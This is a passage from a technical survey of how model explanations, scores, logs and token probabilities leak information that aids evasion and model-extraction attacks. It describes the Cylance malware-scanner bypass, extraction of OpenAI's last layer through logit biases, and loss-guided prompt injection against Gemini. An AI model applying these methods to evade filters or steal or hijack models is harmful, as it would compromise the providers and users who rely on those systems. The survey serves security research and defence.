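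On a deep network, the difference between the input and its counterfactual x′ is perpendicular to the boundary at x′ and describes the model only near that point. But HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT use thousands of queries to look for the closest point across the boundary. If the service returns that point, and measures distance in a way that suits the attacker, the attacker doesn't need to search for it.

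Wachter and colleagues, however, recommend a weighted ℓ1 distance, which divides each feature's change by that feature's typical spread in the data and adds up the results. Minimizing it tends to change only a few features, which makes the explanation easier to read. Suppose the typical spreads of the filter's features are 0.2, 1 and 0.5. The smallest change by this distance is then to raise the second feature by 1, giving (1, 1.5, 1). The attacker has an input that passes, but the change no longer points along w.

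Even when a linear model returns only labels and sparse counterfactuals, the size of the counterfactual change reveals the score up to a constant factor. If the attacker raises the first feature by 1 and queries the model again, the counterfactual raises the second feature by 3 instead of 1. If they raise only the third feature by 1, the counterfactual raises the second by 1.5. These three sizes are proportional to the scores of the three inputs, so the attacker can work out the ratios of all the weights.

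### When a counterfactual is an adversarial example

Wachter and colleagues call DeepFool's output "a counterfactual by a different name", but they note that most attacks spread small changes over many features, and that many adversarial images don't describe a possible world because they lie slightly outside the range of real images. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent, and think they differ in what their features mean to people. For example, an applicant can understand "a higher income" but not a list of altered pixels.

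Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disputes the claim that the two are equivalent. A classifier that is always right still has counterfactuals, because an image of a 3 has a nearest image that the classifier calls a 9. But it has no adversarial examples, because it never errs. Freiesleben therefore requires an adversarial example to be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly.

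His second, less important distinction is that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough. Suppose the nearest counterfactual changes only an applicant's income, and a slightly more distant one changes both income and gender. An applicant who saw only the second would wrongly conclude that gender had mattered.

This account also explains why the same search tends to produce adversarial examples for images but usable explanations for tabular data. Realistic images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the classes are far apart, so the nearest input with a different label usually lies where the model has seen no data and is unreliable. Tabular data has fewer features, with simpler relationships between them, and models extrapolate better on it.

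Freiesleben's distinction is convincing as a definition, but it is little help to the operator of a service. If a spammer and an honest sender submit messages with the same features, (1, 0.5, 1), both get the same counterfactual, which is an adversarial example for the spammer but corrects the filter's mistake for the honest sender. To withhold only the adversarial counterfactuals, the operator would have to know each message's true class, which is what the filter is supposed to predict.

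### Explanations as sufficient conditions

Some explanations give a set of feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, prove an exact relation between these explanations and what they call counterexamples, which are sets of values that guarantee a different decision. The relation requires both kinds of set to be minimal, meaning that no value can be removed without losing the guarantee.

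Their example is a set of rules for deciding whether to wait for a restaurant table. Either of these conditions guarantees "wait":

- the restaurant has some customers, and the estimated wait is at most an hour;
- it is a weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price class, and the estimated wait is at most an hour.

Any of these guarantees "don't wait":

- the estimated wait is over an hour;
- it is not a weekend, and the restaurant is either empty or full;
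- the restaurant is either empty or full, and it is in the top price class.

Each explanation for a decision contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. An attacker who has all the explanations can therefore compute all the counterexamples, pick the one closest to their own input, and keep that input's values for the features the counterexample doesn't specify. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) extends this relation to changes within a distance ε. An explanation is then a minimal set of features that, when held fixed, rules out any adversarial example within that distance.

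The theorem is about the complete set of explanations, but a service normally returns only one. The attacker learns much less from a single explanation. They know that at least one of the listed values has to change, but not whether changing it will be enough.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender refuses applications when the score

0.1 × total debt + 0.2 × largest balance on any one card − 2.4

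is positive, with both amounts in thousands of euros. Past borrowers kept all their debt on one card, so the two amounts were equal and the score was positive exactly when the debt exceeded 8,000. Suppose also that the risk of default depends only on total debt, at 2 per cent per thousand, and that the lender wants to accept risks of up to 16 per cent. The rule then made no mistakes on past borrowers.

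A new applicant owes 10,000 on one card.

| Change | Total debt | Largest balance | Score | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.6 | 20% |
| pay off 2,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 16% |
| move 3,000 to a new card | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 20% |
| pay off 1,200 and move 1,200 | 8,800 | 7,600 | 0 | 17.6% |

Any of the three changes gets the loan. Paying off 2,000 is honest recourse because it reduces the risk as well as the score, while moving 3,000 to a new card is gaming. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the facts behind the decision change. The application with the split debt is also an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, since the lender accepts a risk it meant to refuse.

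The standard search doesn't favour the honest change. The last row shows the closest counterfactual in ℓ2 distance, which leaves the risk above the lender's limit. In plain ℓ1 distance, the pure split is closest, because paying off debt changes both features.

Taking the applicant's effort into account can make this worse. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score. In the paper's model, for a given scoring rule, the recommendation depends on how much an action improves the score and how much effort it takes, but not on how it affects repayment. Effort rises with the square of the amount. If moving money takes a tenth as much effort as paying it off, the easiest way to reach a score of 0 is to pay off about 370 and move about 2,450. The risk then falls only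 from 20 to 19.3 per cent. Avasarala and colleagues propose changing the scoring rule in anticipation of how people will respond, which a later section discusses.

### Limiting the features that may change

A service can exclude features that the person cannot change, such as age, from its counterfactuals. This spares honest applicants advice they can't follow, but it doesn't prevent gaming, because opening a second card is easy. Limiting counterfactuals to feasible changes can even help an attacker. If an attacker can only add keywords to a PDF, as in the experiments of Biggio and colleagues, they can't use a counterfactual that removes keywords, but they can carry out one that only adds them.

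The same limit can also hide evidence of discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed the student's race. Nobody can act on such a counterfactual, but it shows that race affected the prediction.

Holding the gameable feature fixed doesn't work in the loan case. If the largest balance stays at 10,000, the score reaches 0 only when total debt falls to 4,000, which is impossible because the debt on one card can't exceed the total. An applicant who took the advice literally would pay off 6,000 when 2,000 is enough. Paying off the card lowers both features, so the service needs a causal model as well as a list of permitted changes.

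König and colleagues use such a model to find the action that takes the least effort and makes the true outcome favourable with at least a chosen probability. They consider only actions that change causes of that outcome. If the lender requires an 84 per cent chance of repayment, the answer is to pay off 2,000. In their own example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid partly by their symptoms. An ordinary counterfactual may in effect advise a visitor to take cough drops, whereas their method could recommend vaccination but not cough drops.

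In tests on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, the method led to both improvement and acceptance, provided that the causal knowledge was correct. That condition is demanding because the individual version needs the full equations that link the features and the outcome. A weaker version needs only a graph of what causes what, but it assumes that no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once.

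This method never recommends or reveals the split, although the lender's rule still accepts it. An applicant who moves 1,000 to a new card and asks again still owes 10,000, so the advice is still to pay off 2,000. A simpler service might recommend only repayments, choosing the smallest one that the lender's rule accepts. After the same move, it would recommend paying off 1,333 instead of 2,000. Each thousand moved reduces the repayment by 667, so moving 3,000 removes the need for any repayment. The attacker has learned this from two queries, although neither response mentioned a new card.

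Honest applicants can also lose the ability to contest a decision if they are told only how to change it. König and colleagues distinguish recourse from contesting a decision, which requires an explanation that reflects the model's actual reasons. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) similarly separates recourse from auditing the model. An applicant who is told only to pay off 2,000 doesn't learn that the lender penalises people for keeping their debt on one card, and so can't object to it.

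### Evidence from actual evasion

Few published experiments feed a service's counterfactuals directly into an evasion attack. In several of the studies that Oksuz and colleagues survey, attackers instead use counterfactuals to train copies of the target (see the next section). Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the outputs of different algorithms but did not measure how many queries an outside attacker would save. The expected savings in this section are therefore based mostly on geometry. The geometry is exact for a linear model, but for a deep network the savings depend heavily on which distance the service uses and whether its search finds the closest point.

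Researchers have more often used attack methods to improve explanations than the reverse. *ATEX-CF* (2026) does this for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Counterfactual methods for these networks have mostly deleted connections, whereas evasion attacks often add them, and the paper uses ideas from those attacks to build its counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) generates counterfactuals and adversarial examples during training and trains the model on both, to make the model's explanations plausible and actionable. If this moves the boundary so that the nearest input on the other side truly belongs to the other class, the model's counterfactuals should also be less useful for evasion.

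## Copying a model from its outputs and explanations

The attacks described so far use their queries on one input at a time. An attacker can instead use queries to build a copy of the target, run white-box attacks on the copy for as many inputs as they like, and then send the target only the finished adversarial examples. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) credit Papernot and colleagues with first demonstrating this attack. The queries used to build the copy can be harmless inputs, so an operator who closes accounts after ten flagged messages may not notice the copying.

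Researchers call the copying step model extraction. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes accuracy, how often the copy gives the right answer, from fidelity, how often it gives the target's answer, right or wrong. An attacker who wants to evade the target needs fidelity, whereas someone who wants a free replacement for a paid service needs accuracy. The attacker's ideal is a functionally equivalent copy, which agrees with the target on every possible input.

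### Solving for the parameters from confidence scores

Suppose the three-feature filter returns a probability instead of its raw score, using the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). For x = (1, 0.5, 1) it returns p = σ(1), or about 0.73. The attacker undoes the function with log(p/(1 − p)) and gets the equation w·x + b = 1. As with raw scores, four queries are enough to find the three weights and b.

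Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method on logistic regression models, which have exactly this form, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). For a model with d features, d + 1 queries are enough. Their data sets required 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. The attacker can choose all the inputs beforehand and send them in one batch.

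A neural network's outputs also give the attacker equations, but the attacker has to solve them approximately, by training a copy. For a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 98.2 per cent of test inputs and 94.3 per cent of random ones. With 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9 per cent.

Decision trees need a different method. Each leaf of a tree returns its own confidence value, and if the service reports enough decimals, that value identifies the leaf. The attacker varies one feature at a time and uses binary search to find where the confidence value changes, which reveals the tree's thresholds. Tramèr and colleagues recovered two trees from the BigML service this way, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. They also recovered two logistic regressions from Amazon's service, with 650 and 1,485 queries.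 They had trained all four models themselves, in their own accounts. When they used only labels, they got copies that agreed with the target on over 99 per cent of inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Recovering a network from its gradients

For a linear model, one input gradient reveals all the weights at once. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer of h units:

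f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ·x, 0).

Unit i is on when Aᵢ·x is positive and off otherwise. While it is on, it contributes wᵢAᵢ to the input gradient. The gradient therefore stays constant until the input crosses a border where some unit switches, and then it jumps by that unit's wᵢAᵢ.

For example, an attacker could move the input of the two-unit network f(u, v) = 2·max(u, 0) − max(v, 0) along the line u = t − 1, v = t − 3.

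| Position on the line | Units that are on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| t below 1 | none | (0, 0) |
| t between 1 and 3 | the first | (2, 0) |
| t above 3 | both | (2, −1) |

The attacker asks for the gradients at t = 0 and t = 4, sees that they differ, and tries t = 2. The gradient there differs from the one at t = 0, so a unit must switch between 0 and 2. Repeatedly halving the interval locates the switch at t = 1, where the gradient jumps by (2, 0). A new search to the right of t = 1 finds the jump of (0, −1) at t = 3.

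A jump does not show whether a unit switched on or off. For example, a jump of (2, 0) could come from 2·max(u, 0) switching on or from 2·max(−u, 0) switching off. Milli and colleagues find the signs by taking the network's outputs at 2h more points and solving a set of linear equations.

The whole procedure takes O(h log h) queries, because it runs h searches of O(log h) steps each. With more units, the switching points lie closer together, so in the proof the attacker searches a stretch of line about h² long to a resolution of about 1/h³. Each search takes 5 log₂ h halvings, or 33 for 100 units, plus a constant that depends on the risk of failure the attacker accepts.

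The number of features, d, does not appear in this count because each gradient contains d numbers. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters. An attacker who gets one number per query needs on the order of dh queries, here about 78,500. These queries return the value f(x) in Milli and colleagues' analysis, although Oksuz and colleagues describe them as label queries. An attacker who sees only the predicted class would need even more queries.

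The theorem requires exact gradients, a single hidden layer and vectors Aᵢ that are linearly independent, so the network can't have more hidden units than inputs. Jagielski and colleagues note that nobody had implemented the attack. They built a related one that needs no gradients: it looks for the points on a line where the slope of the output changes. It needs the raw outputs as 64-bit numbers, a precision that few customers would miss. (A later section covers the recovery of parameters from language-model interfaces.)

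### Training a copy to match gradients

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues instead train a copy, f̂, to match the target's outputs and, through a second penalty, ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̂(x)‖², its gradients. On handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. On CIFAR-10, copying the same kind of network took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the queries needed for a copy with 75 per cent accuracy by only a factor of ten.

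Gradients helped even more when the attacker had no images and sent random noise. The attacker could then train a digit classifier to 84 per cent accuracy with ten queries that returned gradients, compared with 71 per cent from 10,000 queries that did not. SmoothGrad worked as well as the raw gradient. However, gradients made very little difference when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11 network.

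*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) also assumes an attacker without data. The attacker trains a generator network to produce images on which the copy and the target disagree, then trains the copy on the target's outputs for those images. Improving the generator requires the target's gradient at each generated image. Earlier methods estimated this gradient from extra queries, whereas MEGEX gets it from the explanation. In the experiments, the target returns ten gradients per query, one for each class, which is more than a saliency map of the predicted class would reveal.

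On CIFAR-10, MEGEX reached 92.3 per cent accuracy after 20 million queries, while the same method without explanations reached 80.6 per cent. Oksuz and colleagues summarise what appears to be a later version of the experiment, in which MEGEX needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81.13 per cent and the method without explanations needed 20 million. This eightfold saving is probably too high, because the method without explanations reached 88.1 per cent at 20 million queries in its original paper. In the 2021 experiments, MEGEX passed that level before 10 million queries, so the saving against the stronger baseline is at least twofold. Miura and colleagues also restarted any run that was still below 40 per cent accuracy after 10 million queries, and a real attacker would have to make those queries too. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the explanations made no difference.

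Access to data would reduce the number of queries this attacker needs far more than explanations do. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker the target's CIFAR-10 training images without the labels and used a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. The copy reached 88 per cent accuracy after 250 queries.

Coarser attributions help less. One method that Oksuz and colleagues describe trains the copy to reproduce feature-importance maps as well as predictions. They consider it one of the cleaner tests because only the explanation changes. Adding the maps raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points on two simple image datasets and by 7 to 10 on two harder ones. Another attack, AUTOLYCUS, uses LIME and SHAP explanations to choose its next queries. It needed 100 queries to closely copy a logistic regression model trained on breast cancer data. An attacker with exact confidence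 scores could solve for the model's ten weights and constant with 11 queries.

### Copies from counterfactuals

Each counterfactual gives the attacker a second labelled input, with the opposite label and close to the boundary. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained copies on both. Their main test used the Adult data, US census records from 1994, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The fidelity of the copy after 1,000 queries depended on what the attacker knew about the data:

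| The attacker knows | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| the distribution of the training data | 94–95% |
| only how each feature is distributed by itself | about 93% |
| neither | 84–86% |

An ordinary extraction attack with 8,059 labels and no counterfactuals reached 81 per cent fidelity on the Adult data, but the copy had probably learned little more than to predict the lower income for everyone. It was right about only 76 per cent of people, and about 76 per cent of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less. The same thing seems to have happened on data about credit-card defaults, where the ordinary copy's accuracy of 78 per cent also matches the share of the larger class. If so, the baseline failed to train, and it is unknown how much the counterfactuals leak beyond what the labels do. A constant answer would also agree with the target on about 81 per cent of the Adult data, so fidelity of 84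 to 86 per cent would be only a modest improvement.

Training on an input and its counterfactual also tends to put the copy's boundary in the wrong place. The filter's score is 1 for x = (1, 0.5, 1) and −0.2 for the counterfactual (0.4, 0.5, 1). A copy that separates the two halfway puts its boundary where the true score is 0.4. If the attacker also queries the counterfactual, they might receive a second counterfactual, (0.55, 0.5, 1), with a score of 0.1. A copy that separates the two counterfactuals halfway puts its boundary where the true score is −0.05, much closer to the true boundary at 0. DualCF, by Wang and colleagues, uses this idea, and *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* (2024) also presents the second counterfactual as a remedy for boundary shift. Oksuz and colleagues report that it gives better copies for the same effort.

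Counterfactuals can let an attacker copy a decision tree exactly. If a tree refuses every applicant with an income below 30,000, the closest counterfactual for a refused applicant has an income of 30,000, which gives the attacker a threshold they would otherwise have to find by bisection. Khouna and colleagues recover whole trees and random forests from counterfactuals, in many settings with orders of magnitude fewer queries than the path-finding method of Tramèr and colleagues. Their method requires the service to return counterfactuals that are at least locally optimal, meaning that no small adjustment would bring them closer to the input while still changing the decision.

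### What a copy is worth for evasion

A copy can agree with the target on every ordinary input and still be useless for evasion. Suppose that in ordinary messages the filter's first two features are always equal, like the two debts in the loan example. The three copies below then score every ordinary message exactly as the filter does. The last column shows the ℓ2 size of the change that gets the message (1, 1, 1) past the filter when the attacker follows the copy's gradient.

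| Copy's weights (b = −1) | Fidelity on ordinary messages | Cosine with the filter's gradient | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 0.5) | 100% | 1 | 0.22 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 100% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| (−1, 2, 0.5) | 100% | −0.71 | none works: the filter's score rises |

An attacker cannot tell these copies apart by querying ordinary messages, however many they send, but can do so with a single score for an unusual message such as (1, 0, 1) or a single input gradient. Explanations may therefore help evasion more than a fidelity figure suggests, since they describe the model in directions where ordinary data do not vary. Strongly regularised training would favour the second copy, which has the smallest weights and at least points the attacker in the right direction. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that attacks built on simpler substitutes transfer better.

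Jagielski and colleagues measured how unreliable trained copies are away from ordinary data. They trained ten copies of a clothing-image classifier on the same set of its answers, varying only the random choices made in training. The copies agreed with each other on 93 per cent of test images, but on only 67 per cent of adversarial examples made using the target and 60 per cent of random images. When two copies disagree, at most one of them matches the target. *HODA* (2021) found that copies also agreed with the target much less often on ordinary images that the target got wrong.

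Any adversarial example made on a functionally equivalent copy must also fool the target, and Jagielski and colleagues measured a transfer rate of 100 per cent for their copies. Extraction can therefore amount to white-box access for linear models, trees, and small networks that return precise outputs. For deep networks, the attacker has to rely on a trained copy, and the transfer rate of its adversarial examples has to be measured.

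Few studies of explanations have measured whether evasion attacks built on the copy transfer to the target. Tramèr and colleagues name evasion as a motive but report only agreement between copy and target. Milli and colleagues and Miura and colleagues report the copy's accuracy, and Aïvodji and colleagues report fidelity and accuracy. Oksuz and colleagues' comparison of 13 extraction studies does not list transfer as a measure for any of them. Oliynyk and colleagues found that many papers on black-box evasion measure transfer but not fidelity or accuracy, and left those papers out of their review.

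Some extraction studies do measure transfer, but they don't use explanations. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) reports that adversarial examples made on its copies with the fast gradient sign method fool the original more often than those made on copies from earlier extraction methods. *DeepSteal* (2021) runs projected gradient descent on its copies and counts how many of the resulting images the original still classifies correctly. But its attacker reads parts of the weights from leaks in computer memory, so its results don't show what an attacker could learn from a prediction service's outputs.

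An attacker can also choose queries that prepare the copy for evasion. A method by Papernot and colleagues does this in rounds. The attacker trains a copy on a few labelled inputs, shifts each input one step along the sign of the copy's gradient, asks the target to label the results, and trains again. These steps follow the directions in which the attacker will later search for adversarial examples, so the copy should improve there. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) tests this method and three others, but evaluates the copies by fidelity.

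The closest evidence on explanations comes from Quan and colleagues' evasion experiments, where some attacks used explanations to train a substitute. These attacks used the substitute only to guide further queries to the target, so the experiments don't measure how well adversarial examples made on the substitute transfer to the target.

Copying a deep network may not be worthwhile if its service returns gradients. An attacker with a few inputs to disguise can follow those gradients directly, whereas MEGEX needs millions of queries before the first adversarial example. Copying is worthwhile when the attacker has very many inputs to disguise, when the service flags the intermediate steps of a direct attack, or when the model is simple enough for a few dozen queries to reveal it completely.

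## Logs, error messages, token probabilities and reasoning text

Services also return information that isn't meant as an explanation. Engineers record a model's scores in logs and message headers for debugging, and language-model providers return token probabilities because developers use them. Some of these outputs have helped people fool a live product. Others have revealed a model's parameters, but nobody has shown that this makes evasion easier.

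### Scores in the headers of filtered mail

In 2019, researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint's commercial email filter left its scores in message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, they sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and picked the one that correlated best with the filter's other judgements. This score was usually between 1 and 999, with higher values for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict it from the words in a message, then searched this copy of the filter for words that strongly affected the score. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were associated with good scores, and "software", "99" and "unsub" with bad ones. Malicious emails based on these findings got better scores from the real filter.

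These researchers used their copy to attack the live target, which few of the extraction studies in the previous section did. The header gave them about ten bits of information per message, whereas a spammer normally learns at most whether a message arrived. MITRE says that the researchers bypassed the filter, but gives neither a success rate nor the number of emails they sent. Vulners' *CVE 2019 20634*, which reproduces the public vulnerability record, says only that an attacker can write emails that "receive preferable scores", with the goal of getting malicious ones delivered.

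MITRE also doesn't report testing the same attack without the scores. Without them, a spammer could have trained a substitute model on public collections of spam, and Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors worked about as well with true labels as with the target's answers. The scores were probably most useful for finding words like "tyson", which looks like a quirk of Proofpoint's training data and which a spammer would be unlikely to guess from general knowledge of spam.

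According to MITRE, the filter also issues an error that labels a message as spam when its score is too low. A sender who sees that error has what a label-only attack needs. An error that gives a reason is more useful to the sender. Suppose the three-feature filter rejected x = (1, 0.5, 1) with the message "first feature too high". The sender would know which feature to change and in which direction, and could find out how far to change it with about a dozen queries.

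### A log file and the model behind it

Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers got malware past the software. They switched on detailed logging, which showed each file's score, from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, scored −852.

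The researchers soon no longer needed the log, because the product ran on the customer's own computer and included the model in an encrypted file. They wrote a small program that called the product's own scoring function, and it returned −0.852764 for the same copy of Mimikatz. They also took the software apart and found the 7,000 features, the three weight matrices and the hashed text strings that the model looked for. A separate mechanism could override the model for a few dozen families of programs, including an online game.

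The researchers guessed that Cylance had retrained the main model to accept the game, and that the model now scored any file higher if it contained the game's text strings. They appended those strings to the altered Mimikatz, and its score rose from −852 to 999. The file still works with the strings added, as a PDF does with added keywords.

Skylight Cyber reports that the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85 per cent and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50 per cent, but does not explain the difference.

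According to MITRE, the log exposed the model's inner workings, and the attack succeeded because a second model overrode the first. Skylight Cyber says instead that the log showed scores and that its researchers identified the features by reverse engineering. They considered triggering the override but gave up because it compares thousands of features, some very hard to change. The strings instead changed the main model's score. Skylight Cyber did the research, so its account is more reliable. It makes the case weaker evidence about logs than MITRE's version suggests. Even without the log, the researchers could have scored any file as often as they liked.

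Cylance responded by removing the features that were easiest to tamper with, adding checks for manipulation and changing the model so that a few features could not dominate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the remaining features to leave enough room for tampering. Cylance declared the problem fully fixed in July 2019, but in September Skylight Cyber reported that the method still worked on the home edition.

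Keeping the model on a server would have closed this route, but not all others. MITRE describes a 2021 test in which Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's own malware detectors, whose model ran in the cloud. The customer's machine extracted the features and sent them to the cloud, so the researchers could take the extractor apart and learn what the features were, though not the model's scores or weights. They had the detector label a collection of files, trained a substitute model on the labels, and used the substitute's gradients to alter malicious files. Most of these files evaded the real detector.

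### The last layer of a language model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text p, it gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(W · g(p)).

Here g(p) is a list of h numbers that the earlier layers compute from the text, and W is the last layer, which has h weights for each token. The vocabulary is much larger than h. The first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h between 4,096 and 8,192.

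This restricts the logits a model can produce. Suppose there are three tokens, h is 2, and W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third logit is then always the sum of the other two. If one text gives the logits (2, 1, 3) and another gives (1, 3, 4), every further response is a combination of these two. For example, (0, 5, 5) is twice the second minus the first. An attacker can therefore find h by collecting responses until all new ones are combinations of earlier ones, then counting the responses that were not. The responses also determine W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

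In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to OpenAI's models. The interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but customers could add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose, for instance to discourage a word. A large bias pushes a rare token into the top five. If a bias of 10 puts that token 2 above the token that is normally most likely, its logit without the bias is 8 below that token's. Each query can compare four tokens with the normally most likely one, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 queries for each text.

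The researchers recovered the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12, and found that h was 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they stopped after finding h, which cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were right and asked them not to publish the figures for gpt-3.5-turbo.

Returning fewer probabilities would have made the attack more expensive without preventing it:

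| The service returns | Biases it allows | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| the five highest log-probabilities | wide range | 0.25 | 23 |
| the highest log-probability | −1 or 0 | 1 | 6 |
| only the chosen token | wide range | 3.7 | 18 |

In the last row, the attacker adjusts the biases until the model's choice changes, much as a label-only attacker searches for the decision boundary.

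This leak reveals parameters, but Carlini and colleagues demonstrated no evasion with them and saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer. The formula supports that view, because an input gradient depends on how g(p) changes with the text, and W contains no information about this. The probabilities are more useful for evasion than the layer they reveal, because a score-based attack can use them as scores. Biases extend this to answers that would otherwise be too unlikely to appear in the response.

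### What complete outputs identify

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta developed a very similar method at the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the number of independent ones levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They estimate h at 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two, and suggest that faulty responses account for the excess. This is a reasonable guess, but Carlini and colleagues have not published their exact figure.

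Complete outputs also identify the model, because each model can produce only its own set of combinations, which works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on saved versions of Pythia, a small open model, and found that an output fitted the version that produced it but not those saved just before and after. Customers could use the signature to notice unannounced changes. If the outputs change but the signature stays the same, the provider has probably changed its hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. A match could also expose a company that sells an open model in breach of its licence, unless the company has retrained it slightly to avoid detection.

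An attacker could run the same check. If a closed service turns out to use an unmodified open model, the attacker can download that model and so gain white-box access. Finlayson and colleagues did not test this use, but it would probably help evasion far more than knowing the last layer.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI had already closed a related source of information in 2023 by stopping customers from combining two options that together returned the probabilities of the tokens in their own prompts. According to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI's later response appeared to rely on the large number of queries an attacker needs without probabilities. They object that this protection weakens once somebody has collected and published a model's signature, because anyone can then get further complete outputs with about one twenty-fourth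 as many queries, for a model with 100,000 tokens and an h of 4,096.

Removing the biases altogether would stop the known attacks, though Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings might leak the same numbers. Customers would also lose a tool they use to block unwanted words and control the form of the output. Finlayson and colleagues prefer to keep the access, because it lets outsiders audit the provider and because knowing h does not let a competitor rebuild the model. That argument is sound for h and the last layer but weaker for the probabilities, which can guide an evasion attack directly.

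### Loss values from a fine-tuning service

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on the customer's examples. The service reports the training loss so customers can tell whether the training is working. A common form of this loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the answers in the examples.

Google reported a loss for its Gemini models but did not document how it calculated the loss. For three prompts, *Fun-tuning* (2025) compared the loss for each response with the average log-probability that Google's enterprise interface gave for it. The loss was proportional to the response's total log-probability. The researchers call this relationship a conjecture because they tested only three prompts and assumed that both interfaces used the same underlying model.

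If it holds, the loss gives customers a score for an answer of their own choosing, which the ordinary Gemini interface did not provide. *Fun-tuning* finds that these scores can guide prompt injection attacks on the closed model, in which planted text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. Unlike the recovery of a last layer, this leak has been shown to help attacks on a model's behaviour. It is also hard to close, because honest customers need the same information from the loss that attackers use. A provider that removes probabilities from its chat interface therefore has to check its training interface as well.

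### Reasoning text

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. When a model refuses a request, this text may mention which part of the request led to the refusal and which rule applied, which would give an attacker something like a feature attribution in words. However, reasoning text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and when it doesn't, it can mislead both attackers and honest users.

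When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it withheld the raw reasoning and showed users a summary. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. To keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, OpenAI did not want to train the model to make it presentable, and it did not want to show users the unpolished result. The competitive reason was presumably, in part, to stop rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning.

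DeepSeek showed the full reasoning of R1 when it released the model in January 2025. It also published the weights, so anyone could run the model and read the reasoning anyway. Anthropic displayed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but warned that attackers might use it to find better ways around the model's safeguards. With the Claude 4 models, in May 2025, it began using a smaller model to summarize long reasoning. Google introduced reasoning summaries for Gemini the same year. These policies can change quickly, as Anthropic's did within three months, so the choices of 2024 and 2025 are an unreliable guide to what a particular service shows in late 2026.

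Anthropic explicitly cited evasion as a concern, while OpenAI's stated reasons were mostly about other things. Measuring how much protection a summary gives would require comparing how well evasion attacks work with the full reasoning text, with the summary and with neither, which is the kind of marginal comparison Oksuz and colleagues ask for.

When a provider withholds reasoning text, developers can't see where the reasoning went wrong if their application gives a wrong answer, although they usually pay for the hidden tokens. Outside researchers who want to know whether reasoning text reflects a model's actual process can't tell from a summary whether the model or the summariser left out a step, so they have to work on open models or ask the provider for access.

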